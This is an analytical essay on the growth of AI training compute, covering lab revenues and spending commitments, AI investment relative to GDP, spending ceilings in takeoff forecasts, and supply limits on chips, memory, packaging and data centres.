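The four firms are adding about $314 billion to their yearly spending in 2026 and are forecast to add another $310 billion in 2027. Adding a similar amount each year means that percentage growth falls, and percentage growth determines OOMs a year. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks spending might even peak in 2026, or at least pause. So far, though, forecasts have been too low. The four firms raised their guidance for 2026 by about $90 billion between January and October, and TrendForce has already raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%.

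### Where the growth of training compute came from

Compute for the largest training run can grow because a lab spends more on computing, each dollar buys more, the run lasts longer, or the run uses a larger share of the lab's chips. The first three have measured growth rates, so the fourth can be estimated as the growth they don't explain.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or 4.1-fold a year. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chips gives 2.75-fold yearly growth in spending. This is plausible, since OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025 and the company plans to triple it in 2026. Epoch AI found from 38 models that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

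| Source of growth | Multiple per year | OOMs per year | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for the lab's computing | 2.75 | 0.44 | Until spending saturates |
| Better chips per dollar | 1.49 | 0.17 | Until hardware nears its limits |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 0.15 | Until runs last about nine months |
| Larger share of the lab's chips | about 0.9 | –0.06 | Until the run uses most of the chips |
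| Total: the largest run | 5 | 0.70 | |

The rows cover different years and the calculation assumes that OpenAI is typical, so the small negative number shows only that increases in the share of chips probably contributed little to growth. Better chips supply about a quarter of the growth, and they are the only one of the four sources that doesn't depend on a budget or a share.

Longer runs are plainly a one-off. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must choose its chips and algorithms when the run begins. A run of L years performs an amount of computation proportional to L. But an earlier start means worse chips and algorithms, by a factor of e^(gL), where g is the combined continuous rate at which they improve:

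> effective compute ∝ L × e^(–gL), which is largest when L = 1/g

Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. The continuous rates are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to a g of 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/g, or 0.71 years (8.6 months). If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach this length in about May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The compute used in the largest run will then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

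The same formula implies that a slowdown would partly relax the limit. If chips and algorithms improved half as fast, the best length for a training run would double to 17 months, and developers could gain another 0.3 OOMs by training for longer. They would get this gain only once, and the longer runs would delay each new model by most of a year.

Giving a training run a larger share of the lab's chips is also a one-time gain, and it would leave fewer chips for the experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms.

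### Is growth already slowing?

Different measures give different answers:

| Quantity | Earlier growth | Latest growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | about 6-fold (2023) | 2.5-fold a year (since 2024) |
| World spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold (2024) | 1.6-fold (2025) |
| Nvidia's revenue | about 1.7-fold a year (AI sales after 2023) | 2.0-fold (year to the third quarter of fiscal 2027) |
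| Four firms' capital expenditure | 1.66-fold (2025) | about 1.75-fold (2026, guidance) |
| OpenAI's total compute | 3.7-fold (2024) | 4.5-fold (2025) |

The clearest slowdown came after 2023, when the first rush to buy chips ended. Epoch AI found some evidence that chip sales slowed further after 2024, but it was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026. Nvidia has since had a record quarter, and the computing power of the chips Broadcom ships for Google doubled in one quarter, both of which are evidence for a lull.

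An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold. Labs could keep this up for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, but after that the growth of training runs would have to slow. The comparison overstates the gap because the 2.2 is growth in dollars (from about $6 billion to $13 billion a year) and the five is growth in operations. Adjusting for better chips raises the 2.2 to about 3.3, and the later estimate from OpenAI's power use is higher still.

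A gap does appear in R&D compute, which training runs draw on. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. In 2025 it used roughly half its compute for R&D, or about $8 billion of a $16 billion total. R&D compute grew only 1.6-fold in dollars, or perhaps 2.4-fold in operations, because customers were using a larger share of the chips. For its largest run to grow fivefold that year, OpenAI would have had to double the run's share of R&D compute. It could do that about three times before the run used most of its R&D compute. The gap may have narrowed in 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, and if half of that goes to R&D, its spending on R&D compute triples.

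Planned growth for 2027 is slower. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its power would only double in 2027, and its compute would grow about threefold instead of fourfold. Data centre plans show a similar slowdown. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and if no other site is larger by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

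Even if spending keeps growing at its present rate, the largest run can't grow fivefold a year for long. The computing power that the industry adds each year is growing by 0.40 OOMs a year, and the largest run by 0.70. The other 0.30 has to come from longer runs and a rising share of the world's chips. A rising share also contributes 0.30 in Davidson's toy model, so the slowdown he assumed at saturation is about what current trends imply, at least for physical compute. If spending on chips also stopped growing, only the 0.17 from better chips would remain.

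### Ahead of Davidson's schedule

In 2022 Davidson guessed that the largest training run would cost about $4 billion in 2030. He expected a 400-fold increase over eight years, which implies a starting cost of about $10 million and growth of 2.1-fold a year. At the measured growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, the cost would rise from $10 million in mid-2022 to roughly $2.8 billion by the end of 2026 and pass $4 billion in the spring of 2027.

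OpenAI's budget gives a similar figure. If half of its $50 billion goes to R&D in 2026 and a tenth of that half goes to final training runs, those runs cost $2.5 billion, though several models may share the money. An estimate based on Grok 4 is higher. At 30% of peak speed, its training took about 460 million H100-hours. OpenAI paid roughly $2 per H100-hour in 2025, judging by its compute bill and the average size of its fleet, and at that price Grok 4's training would have cost $0.9 billion. Seventeen months of growth at 3.5-fold a year raises this to about $5.5 billion. That is probably too high for a company like xAI, which owns most of its chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's margin on them.

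So the largest run probably costs between $2.5 billion and $5.5 billion at the end of 2026, and developers have reached, or will soon reach, Davidson's figure for 2030 three or four years early. Spending also has less room to grow, because the ceiling in Bio Anchors, 1% of US GDP, is now a little over $300 billion, only about 60 to 120 times the cost of the largest run. At 3.5-fold growth a year, spending would reach that ceiling in about 2030 rather than 2044.

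## How much more can be spent before revenue and GDP set a limit?

Whether spending on a single training run ever reaches 1% of US GDP depends on how much customers pay for AI. Until their payments cover the costs, it also depends on how long investors are willing to make up the difference.

### What the labs earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growth of 47% a quarter is still about 4.6-fold a year. If it lasted two more years, Anthropic's annualized revenue would rise from $68 billion to over $1.4 trillion, more than 4% of US GDP, so growth will have to slow much further.

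OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, presumably compared with the quarter before (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Its operating loss was about $10.9 billion (GameBusiness.jp, *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026).

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
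| Growth over the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 | $1.03 |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates from the company's share prospectus that this rose to about $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter was weaker. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to buy expensive computing power on short contracts, and that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth.

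OpenAI's strong quarter may have been a one-off. Business customers spent twice as much as in the previous quarter, and OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $50 billion. But the company has struggled to increase sales since September and is missing its internal targets, according to a Guardian story quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

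The two labs, the best-known sellers of AI, together earned $27 billion in the quarter. That is about 13% of the over $210 billion invested by the four largest builders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. This comparison overstates the gap, because those four firms also rent computers to thousands of other customers and use AI in their own products.

### What the labs have promised to spend

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown even faster than its revenue. A draft prospectus in September listed $518 billion of compute commitments (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). By late October, seven infrastructure contracts with Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and others totaled $630 billion. In November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. The three totals may not count exactly the same things, but it is clear that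 commitments rose.

Tully notes that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion. That $441 billion equals six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, and that the fixed bills would squeeze Anthropic's margins if demand slowed.

OpenAI's best-known figure dates from November 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and predicted revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. That total implies far slower growth than the tripling planned for 2026. If OpenAI's compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026 grew by 34% a year, the eight years from 2026 to 2033 would add up to $1.4 trillion, and the budget for 2030 would be about $160 billion.

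Labs' commitments are a poor forecast of their spending. Spending could be higher, because labs keep signing new contracts, or lower, because a lab that runs short of money will renegotiate or default. Still, even commitments that sound reckless are compatible with a sharp slowdown in spending growth.

### How companies pay for the build-out

The largest builders already had very profitable businesses in advertising, software and retail, and could at first pay for data centres from those businesses' operating cash flow. That is no longer enough even for Google, which by June 2026 planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That sum is about 40% of what its parent company, Alphabet, expects to invest in 2026.

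The labs depend far more on outside money. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, but it needed only $482 million of capital because its suppliers were buying the equipment. It now plans to buy chips for some data centres itself. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so a growing share of AI investment may soon appear in the labs' accounts instead of their suppliers'.

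Anthropic has so far raised more money by selling shares than by any other means. It raised $65 billion privately in May and a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic had offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This would have raised only $74 billion, even at the top price and with the extra shares that the banks could buy. Investors therefore bought more shares, or paid more for them, than the company had planned two days earlier.

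Anthropic now has roughly $225 billion, including the $147 billion of cash and credit it had in September. That would cover its operating costs for three years at the current rate, but only half of what it owes under contracts it can't cancel.

Debt is harder to trace, because much of it sits with companies set up to own a particular data centre. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on the investment site Augment, describes one such deal from June 2026. Investors would buy about $35.5 billion of notes, which would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, would cover some of the senior lenders' losses if the equipment were worth less than expected. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

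This kind of supplier financing lets a chipmaker sell more chips than its customers could otherwise afford, but in a downturn the supplier loses money on the guarantee as well as sales. A cloud company that borrows to build data centres for a lab, and counts on the lab's payments to repay the loan, is exposed to the same risk less directly. These arrangements raise the limit on spending while growth is fast but can lower it abruptly when growth falters.

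### AI investment as a share of GDP

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026. US GDP is about $32 trillion, so their investment would be as much as 2.6% of GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026) cites an estimate by Ana Galvao of Bloomberg that equates $1.6 trillion with 1.3% of world output, which implies that world output is about $123 trillion. The five firms' investment would be at most 0.7% of that.

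Neither percentage measures AI investment exactly, because the $828 billion includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing and leaves out Chinese firms, SpaceX and smaller cloud companies. Subtracting the $162 billion that the five firms invested in 2022, before the boom, leaves 2.1% of US GDP. Including more companies raises the total. TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies will invest over $1.5 trillion in 2027, which implies about $940 billion in 2026, or nearly 0.8% of world output.

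Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* lists the usual historical comparisons for AI spending. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP. Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001. Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of one year's GDP. Economic historians usually put the peak of railway investment, in 1847, at around 7% of GDP.

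| Build-out | What the figure counts | Share of the country's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | Government spending | 0.4% |
| Apollo, peak year | Government spending | 0.4% |
| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | Companies' investment | about 1% a year |
| Five technology firms, 2025 | Companies' investment | 1.5% |
| Five technology firms, 2026 | Companies' investment | 2.6% |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | Companies' investment | about 4% a year |
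| British railways, 1847 | Companies' investment | about 7% |

The railways and telecoms are the fairer comparisons, since private investors paid for them and expected a return. As a share of US GDP, AI spending has already passed telecoms and is about two thirds of the railways' average. Dividing by US GDP somewhat overstates the burden, because the five firms also build and raise money abroad.

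The railways also had the advantage over AI that much of what they built lasted for decades. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, a three-year-old chip will compete with new ones that do 3.3 times as much for the same price. AI companies must keep investing just to replace what they have, so a given share of GDP buys them less lasting capacity than it bought the railways. The railway and telecoms booms are evidence that private investors can put several percent of GDP into a new technology for a few years, but both ended in a crash, so they offer little evidence that investors can do it for longer.

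### How many years until spending reaches a ceiling

Suppose AI spending and GDP both grow exponentially. Spending's share of GDP then grows at the difference between the two rates, which gives the time until it reaches any ceiling:

> years until the ceiling = ln(ceiling ÷ current spending) ÷ (spending growth – GDP growth)

The ceiling and current spending must be in the same units, and both growth rates must be continuous. Company accounts report spending in current dollars, so GDP growth must include inflation too. The OECD expects the world economy to grow 3.3% in 2027, with inflation of 3.7% in the G20, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Together these give a continuous GDP growth rate of about 7%, including inflation.

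The table starts from $828 billion in mid-2026 and compares two growth rates. The higher rate, 70% a year (53% continuously compounded), is the trend since 2023. The lower rate, 42% a year (35% continuously compounded), is analysts' forecast for 2027. For simplicity, the table uses the same 7% growth rate for US GDP as for world GDP.

| Ceiling | In today's dollars | Years at 70% growth | Years at 42% growth |
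|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of US GDP | $0.6 trillion | already passed | already passed |
| 5% of US GDP | $1.6 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 10% of US GDP | $3.2 trillion | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 2% of world output | $2.5 trillion | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 5% of world output | $6.2 trillion | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 10% of world output | $12.3 trillion | 5.9 | 9.6 |

For example, $828 billion is 0.67% of world output, and the natural logarithm of 10 ÷ 0.67 is 2.7. Dividing by 0.46, the difference between 53% and 7%, gives 5.9 years. At that pace, spending would reach 10% of world output in the spring of 2032.

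Raising the ceiling from 2% to 10% of world output delays saturation by only 3.5 years at the faster rate and 5.7 at the slower one. The saturation date depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even a fivefold disagreement about the ceiling changes the date little. Errors in current spending also have a small effect for the same reason. If only half of the $828 billion is really for AI, each date is 1.5 years later at the faster rate.

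A fivefold higher ceiling on spending allows 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more spending, however quickly companies use it. Training compute now grows by about that much in a single year.

Whether growth stays exponential matters more. If the five firms' total rose by $310 billion every year, about what the four largest of them are adding in 2026, its share of world output would peak at about 1.6% in the late 2030s. The share would then fall because the economy would be growing faster than AI spending. In that case, spending growth would fade gradually rather than hit a ceiling on a particular date.

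### The ceilings in forecasting models

The two spending ceilings that matter most for takeoff forecasts apply to a single training run. Bio Anchors sets the ceiling at 1% of US GDP, or about $320 billion today. Davidson sets it at about 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion.

Davidson also limits one training run to about 10% of the world's computation, so a run that costs 1% of world output implies that total spending on AI compute can reach 10% of output. If total spending could reach 30%, the limit for one run would be 3% of output, or $3.7 trillion.

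The largest run's probable cost at the end of 2026 is $2.5 billion to $5.5 billion. That cost could grow 220- to 490-fold, or about 2.5 OOMs, before it reached Davidson's ceiling, and about 2 OOMs before it reached the Bio Anchors ceiling.

The choice between the two ceilings has very little effect on when spending reaches its limit. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it reaches Davidson's ceiling in 2031 or early 2032, only 14 months after the Bio Anchors one. Allowing AI compute 30% of world output instead of 10% adds another 11 months. Even under Davidson's ceiling, if takeoff began today, rising spending could cover at most about two thirds of a compute gap of four OOMs. Growth in the economy, better chips and better algorithms would have to supply the rest.

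Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* sets a much tighter limit than these, though its figure of $770 billion looks similar. That figure is the price of a training system's hardware, which can train several models before it wears out. If the system lasts five years and a run occupies it for six months, the run accounts for a tenth of that price, or $77 billion, which is about a quarter of the Bio Anchors ceiling. By the same reasoning, a six-month run that cost $320 billion would need hardware worth $3.2 trillion, a tenth of US GDP.

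### How much revenue the spending needs

All of these ceilings are guesses about what investors and governments would tolerate. A rough calculation of what investors need to earn gives a better idea of which ones are realistic.

If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, each dollar spent on it must bring in 26 cents a year after electricity and staff are paid for. The five firms will have invested about $1.8 trillion from 2022 to 2026, so they need roughly $490 billion a year to earn that return. Some of that will come from their older businesses, which part of the investment serves. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and that must also cover many costs besides compute.

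Companies can reach a level of investment with revenue far too small to sustain it. When investment grows 70% a year, most of the equipment is new, and the yearly income it requires is about 60% of that year's investment. If investment then stops growing, the required income rises to about 130% of yearly investment within five years, as equipment accumulates.

Holding AI investment at 2% of world output would require income of about 2.6% of world output, or $3.2 trillion a year at today's prices. Xinhua reports that the OECD expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year if firms use it more widely and intensively. After five years, that would make the world economy about 1% to 3% larger than it would otherwise be. Even at the top of that range, AI companies would need to capture nearly all of the gain to sustain investment at the 2% ceiling.

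Spending 10% of world output on AI would require income equal to 13% of world output. Automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, or 8% of world output. So 10% is a plausible limit only for a world well into takeoff, where automation has already raised how much the economy can spend on AI. Until then, a limit of around 1% or 2% seems more realistic. If spending grows 70% a year, it would reach 1% in about ten months and 2% in late 2028.

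### Will investment stall first?

Investors could also lose patience well before spending reaches any of these levels. The OECD warned in December 2026 that profits from AI might disappoint, and that heavy borrowing would then make the fall in markets worse. According to 冯's account of the report, this would reduce computing power because disappointing earnings lower share prices and make it more expensive to borrow or refinance, so companies postpone or abandon data centres. New chips also make existing ones less valuable, so firms that have pledged their chips as collateral can borrow less when they most need the money.

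Galvao thinks the risk of a sharp reversal is rising, because share prices have slipped, credit has tightened, and political opposition to data centres has grown. She modelled a 20% fall in US shares, wider credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay), and a temporary halt to data centre investment. In that scenario, world GDP would be 1.3% ($1.6 trillion) lower in the first year, and the US economy would almost stop growing. The loss is about twice what the five firms will invest in 2026, so the damage would spread far beyond AI.

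Others expect revenue to arrive in time. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, because revenue would grow fast enough to persuade companies to keep investing. Analysts now expect $1.04 trillion from four firms alone, though many readers found his forecast absurd when he made it. Altman's forecast of hundreds of billions in revenue by 2030 also looks less far-fetched now that Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in one year. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* describes a scenario in which developers can't afford enough compute for a time, until improving AI attracts the capital to buy more. The report doesn't treat this scenario as likelier than its others.

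Anthropic's revenue has outgrown its compute costs, which makes it the best evidence for the optimists. OpenAI is the best evidence against them. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". Investors seem undecided. They paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares in November, then sold technology stocks two weeks later on news that OpenAI was missing its targets.

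Slower growth in spending looks more likely than either a crash or several more years of 70% growth. Analysts expect 42% in 2027, and the labs' commitments don't require much more than that. A slowdown to 42% would have only a modest effect on the growth of effective compute, because spending growth of 70% adds 0.23 OOMs a year and growth of 42% adds 0.15, while better algorithms may add 0.45.

A crash would delay progress more, but perhaps not by as much as the financial damage suggests. A year in which spending stays flat instead of growing 70% loses 0.23 OOMs, or four to seven months of takeoff at the speeds in Davidson's toy model. Companies would still add chips that year, but no faster than the year before. A crash would also leave spending further below its ceiling. If AI then became much more useful, companies could raise spending quickly again, so a crash before takeoff might delay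 full automation but make the takeoff itself faster.

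## How fast can chips, power and data centres be added?

Higher spending speeds up AI training only if it buys more computing power, not just more expensive chips. Chip factories, memory makers and electricity suppliers need years to expand. AI companies have so far avoided much of this wait by taking over production capacity that used to serve phones and PCs, but that capacity is running out.

### Taking capacity from other chips

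An advanced AI chip has three main parts. Logic chips do the arithmetic, and manufacturers cut them from silicon discs called wafers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the logic chips. Advanced packaging joins the two with very short, dense wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips and does most of the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

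Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025:

| Ingredient | Four designers' share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, by value | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | over 90% |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | about 12% |

When AI uses a small share of a chipmaking input, AI chip designers can outbid other customers, and AI's use can grow much faster than total supply. Once AI uses nearly all of the supply, growth depends on new factories. Memory and packaging have already reached that point, but logic had not in 2025.

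TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. That is 1.8-fold a year, a continuous rate of 60%. The time for which AI can keep outgrowing the total supply of wafers has the same form as the time until spending reaches a ceiling:

> years of fast growth left = ln(largest possible share ÷ current share) ÷ (growth of AI wafers – growth of all wafers)

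Suppose the total supply grows 22% a year, as Davidson estimates, and AI can take at most 80% of it. Starting from a 12% share in early 2025, AI's fast growth lasts five years, until about 2030.

The newest production lines will fill up sooner. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027 (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*). These lines brought in about a third of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and all its leading-edge lines brought in 69%. AI's share of leading-edge revenue was therefore at least 29%, and fast growth from that share would end in the spring of 2029. The 29% may include the processors and network chips in AI servers, so it isn't strictly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%.

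Much of the extra capacity comes from wafers freed by falling smartphone sales, as expensive memory has led people to buy fewer phones. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. But raising AI's share of leading-edge production from 29% to 80% would increase its wafer supply only 2.8-fold, or 0.44 OOMs, and TSMC can make that shift only once.

### Shortages of packaging, memory and logic

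Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Based on the midpoints of industry estimates, TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew 2.2-fold a year even though AI already used nearly all of it, so an industry can sometimes expand very quickly just by building new capacity, without diverting any from other uses. But packaging lines are much cheaper than logic factories. In 2026, TSMC is putting 70% to 80% of its capital budget into advanced logic and only 10% to 20% into packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

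Growth in packaging capacity is slowing too. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected capacity of 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up about 43% in a year. But C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was in such short supply that it was limiting customers' growth, and that he would welcome a rival technology to take some of the demand.

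Memory became the tightest constraint during 2025. Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. For a time, American export controls had left more memory for American chip designers by cutting off Chinese buyers. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the chips' circuits. At least one memory maker now has a gross margin of 86%, according to Wei, so buyers are evidently paying much higher prices as well as getting more memory.

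Logic has since also become scarce, because Nvidia's next generation of chips needs 3-nanometre wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argues that Anthropic, which added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026, would have added even more with more compute. In the spring, SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand fully for at least two years.

TSMC is building nearly 20 factories, 13 of them in Taiwan. In October 2026 it gave these dates for new 3-nanometre production, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026):

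| New factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC also expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, to more than double in 2027. The chip shortage should therefore ease somewhat in 2027 and 2028 if memory makers keep up.

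### Davidson's 22% estimate

Davidson asked how quickly the world could expand chip production if it was trying as hard as it could. His central estimate in the *Takeoff speeds report* is a continuous rate of 22%, which is 25% a year. He would be surprised by less than 10% or more than 40%. He describes his numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and the evidence for this one is indeed thin:

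| Evidence | Observed growth | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

Davidson averaged the midpoints of the three ranges, all of which are imperfect proxies. TSMC's revenue depends on prices as well as output, and its workforce grew only 8% a year, so he doubted that it could sustain 30% growth in output. Wartime governments could refit existing factories to make shells, but refitting factories to make cutting-edge chips is hardly possible. The third row assumes that the number of chip factories doubles in the two to five years it takes to build one, which Davidson himself finds aggressive. He also considered the AI chip market, which was growing at about 30%, but set it aside because AI chips were probably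 displacing other chips.

AI wafers have since grown at 60%, nearly three times his estimate, but much of that growth came from AI chips displacing other chips, so it doesn't refute him. TSMC's total revenue is a fairer test, because replacing one chip with another raises it only if the new chip is more valuable. TSMC expects revenue to grow about 44% in 2026, a continuous rate of 36%, and fourth-quarter revenue to be 58% higher than a year earlier, a continuous rate of 46%. Output has presumably grown less than revenue, because newer generations of wafers cost more.

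Replacing Davidson's figure for TSMC with 36% raises the average of his three midpoints from 22% to 26%, or 30% a year, so his guess looks somewhat low but about the right size. Investment plans suggest similar growth. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expect $75 billion in 2027, a rise of 21%, while the bank UBS expects $90 billion, a rise of 45%.

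TSMC could probably expand faster if it planned for all the demand its customers forecast. Wei said in July that he trusts each customer's forecast but discounts their sum: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC also won't commit to a schedule for the extra $100 billion it plans to invest in Arizona, because the timing depends on the market. Davidson's estimate assumes a world that has fully "woken up" to AI, but TSMC is still hedging against a fall in demand.

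His rate covers only growth in the number of chips, but the chips also improve. If the computing power sold each year grows 2.5-fold and AI wafers grow 1.8-fold, each wafer delivers about 1.4 times as much computing power as one from the year before. The next table assumes that this improvement continues when displacement ends.

| Growth of AI wafers | Wafers per year | Computing power per year | OOMs per year |
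|---|---|---|---|
| While displacing other chips, as now | 1.8-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| In line with TSMC's 2026 revenue | 1.44-fold | 2.0-fold | 0.30 |
| At Davidson's 22% | 1.25-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.23 |

Davidson's toy model doesn't include this slowdown, because its supply of AI chips grows at 22% throughout.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argue that a lab's compute will grow more slowly as it gets larger, even if investors remain willing to pay. They say investors will fund expansion in steps because nobody knows what AI will earn, and each step will take longer than the last because bigger projects take longer to build.

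A developer that scaled up a thousandfold at once would pay at least a thousand times as much, and would lose nearly all of it if the returns were disappointing. It is safer to scale up tenfold, sell the product, and then decide whether to continue. Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in 2024 was met with disbelief. The economic model *GATE* implies that $25 trillion should be invested immediately, which Edelman and Ho consider dubious.

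Their estimates of lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it, are as follows:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
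| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years because lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers must then install them and reduce defects. Building a new factory in the United States takes about three years, and permits can add more time.

The table implies roughly one more year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute when Edelman and Ho wrote. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but with longer lead times Edelman and Ho expect it in about 2035.

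A delay of five years may seem too long, since a trillion dollars is less than two OOMs above $15 billion. But the delays accumulate if each round of investment must wait for the one before. Reaching a trillion dollars takes 5.3 rounds of 2.2-fold growth. The first takes a year, and each one adds 0.34 OOMs, so the next takes about 0.34 years longer:

> years needed ≈ n + 0.34 × n² ÷ 2, where n = 5.3 rounds

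This gives ten years instead of 5.3, which matches the dates of 2035 and 2030 respectively. By the end, a round takes nearly three years and compute grows only 1.3-fold a year.

The result depends heavily on how much lead times lengthen. Edelman and Ho say that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, which doesn't quite fit their rule of one year. By the same formula, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2034, and four months would put it in 2032.

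Edelman and Ho also give reasons the delays might be shorter. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for a product. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A government crash programme or construction robots might shorten the delays further. Edelman and Ho are confident about the direction of the effect but not its size. The effect also applies to a lab's total compute, and the largest training run can grow faster than that total for a year or two.

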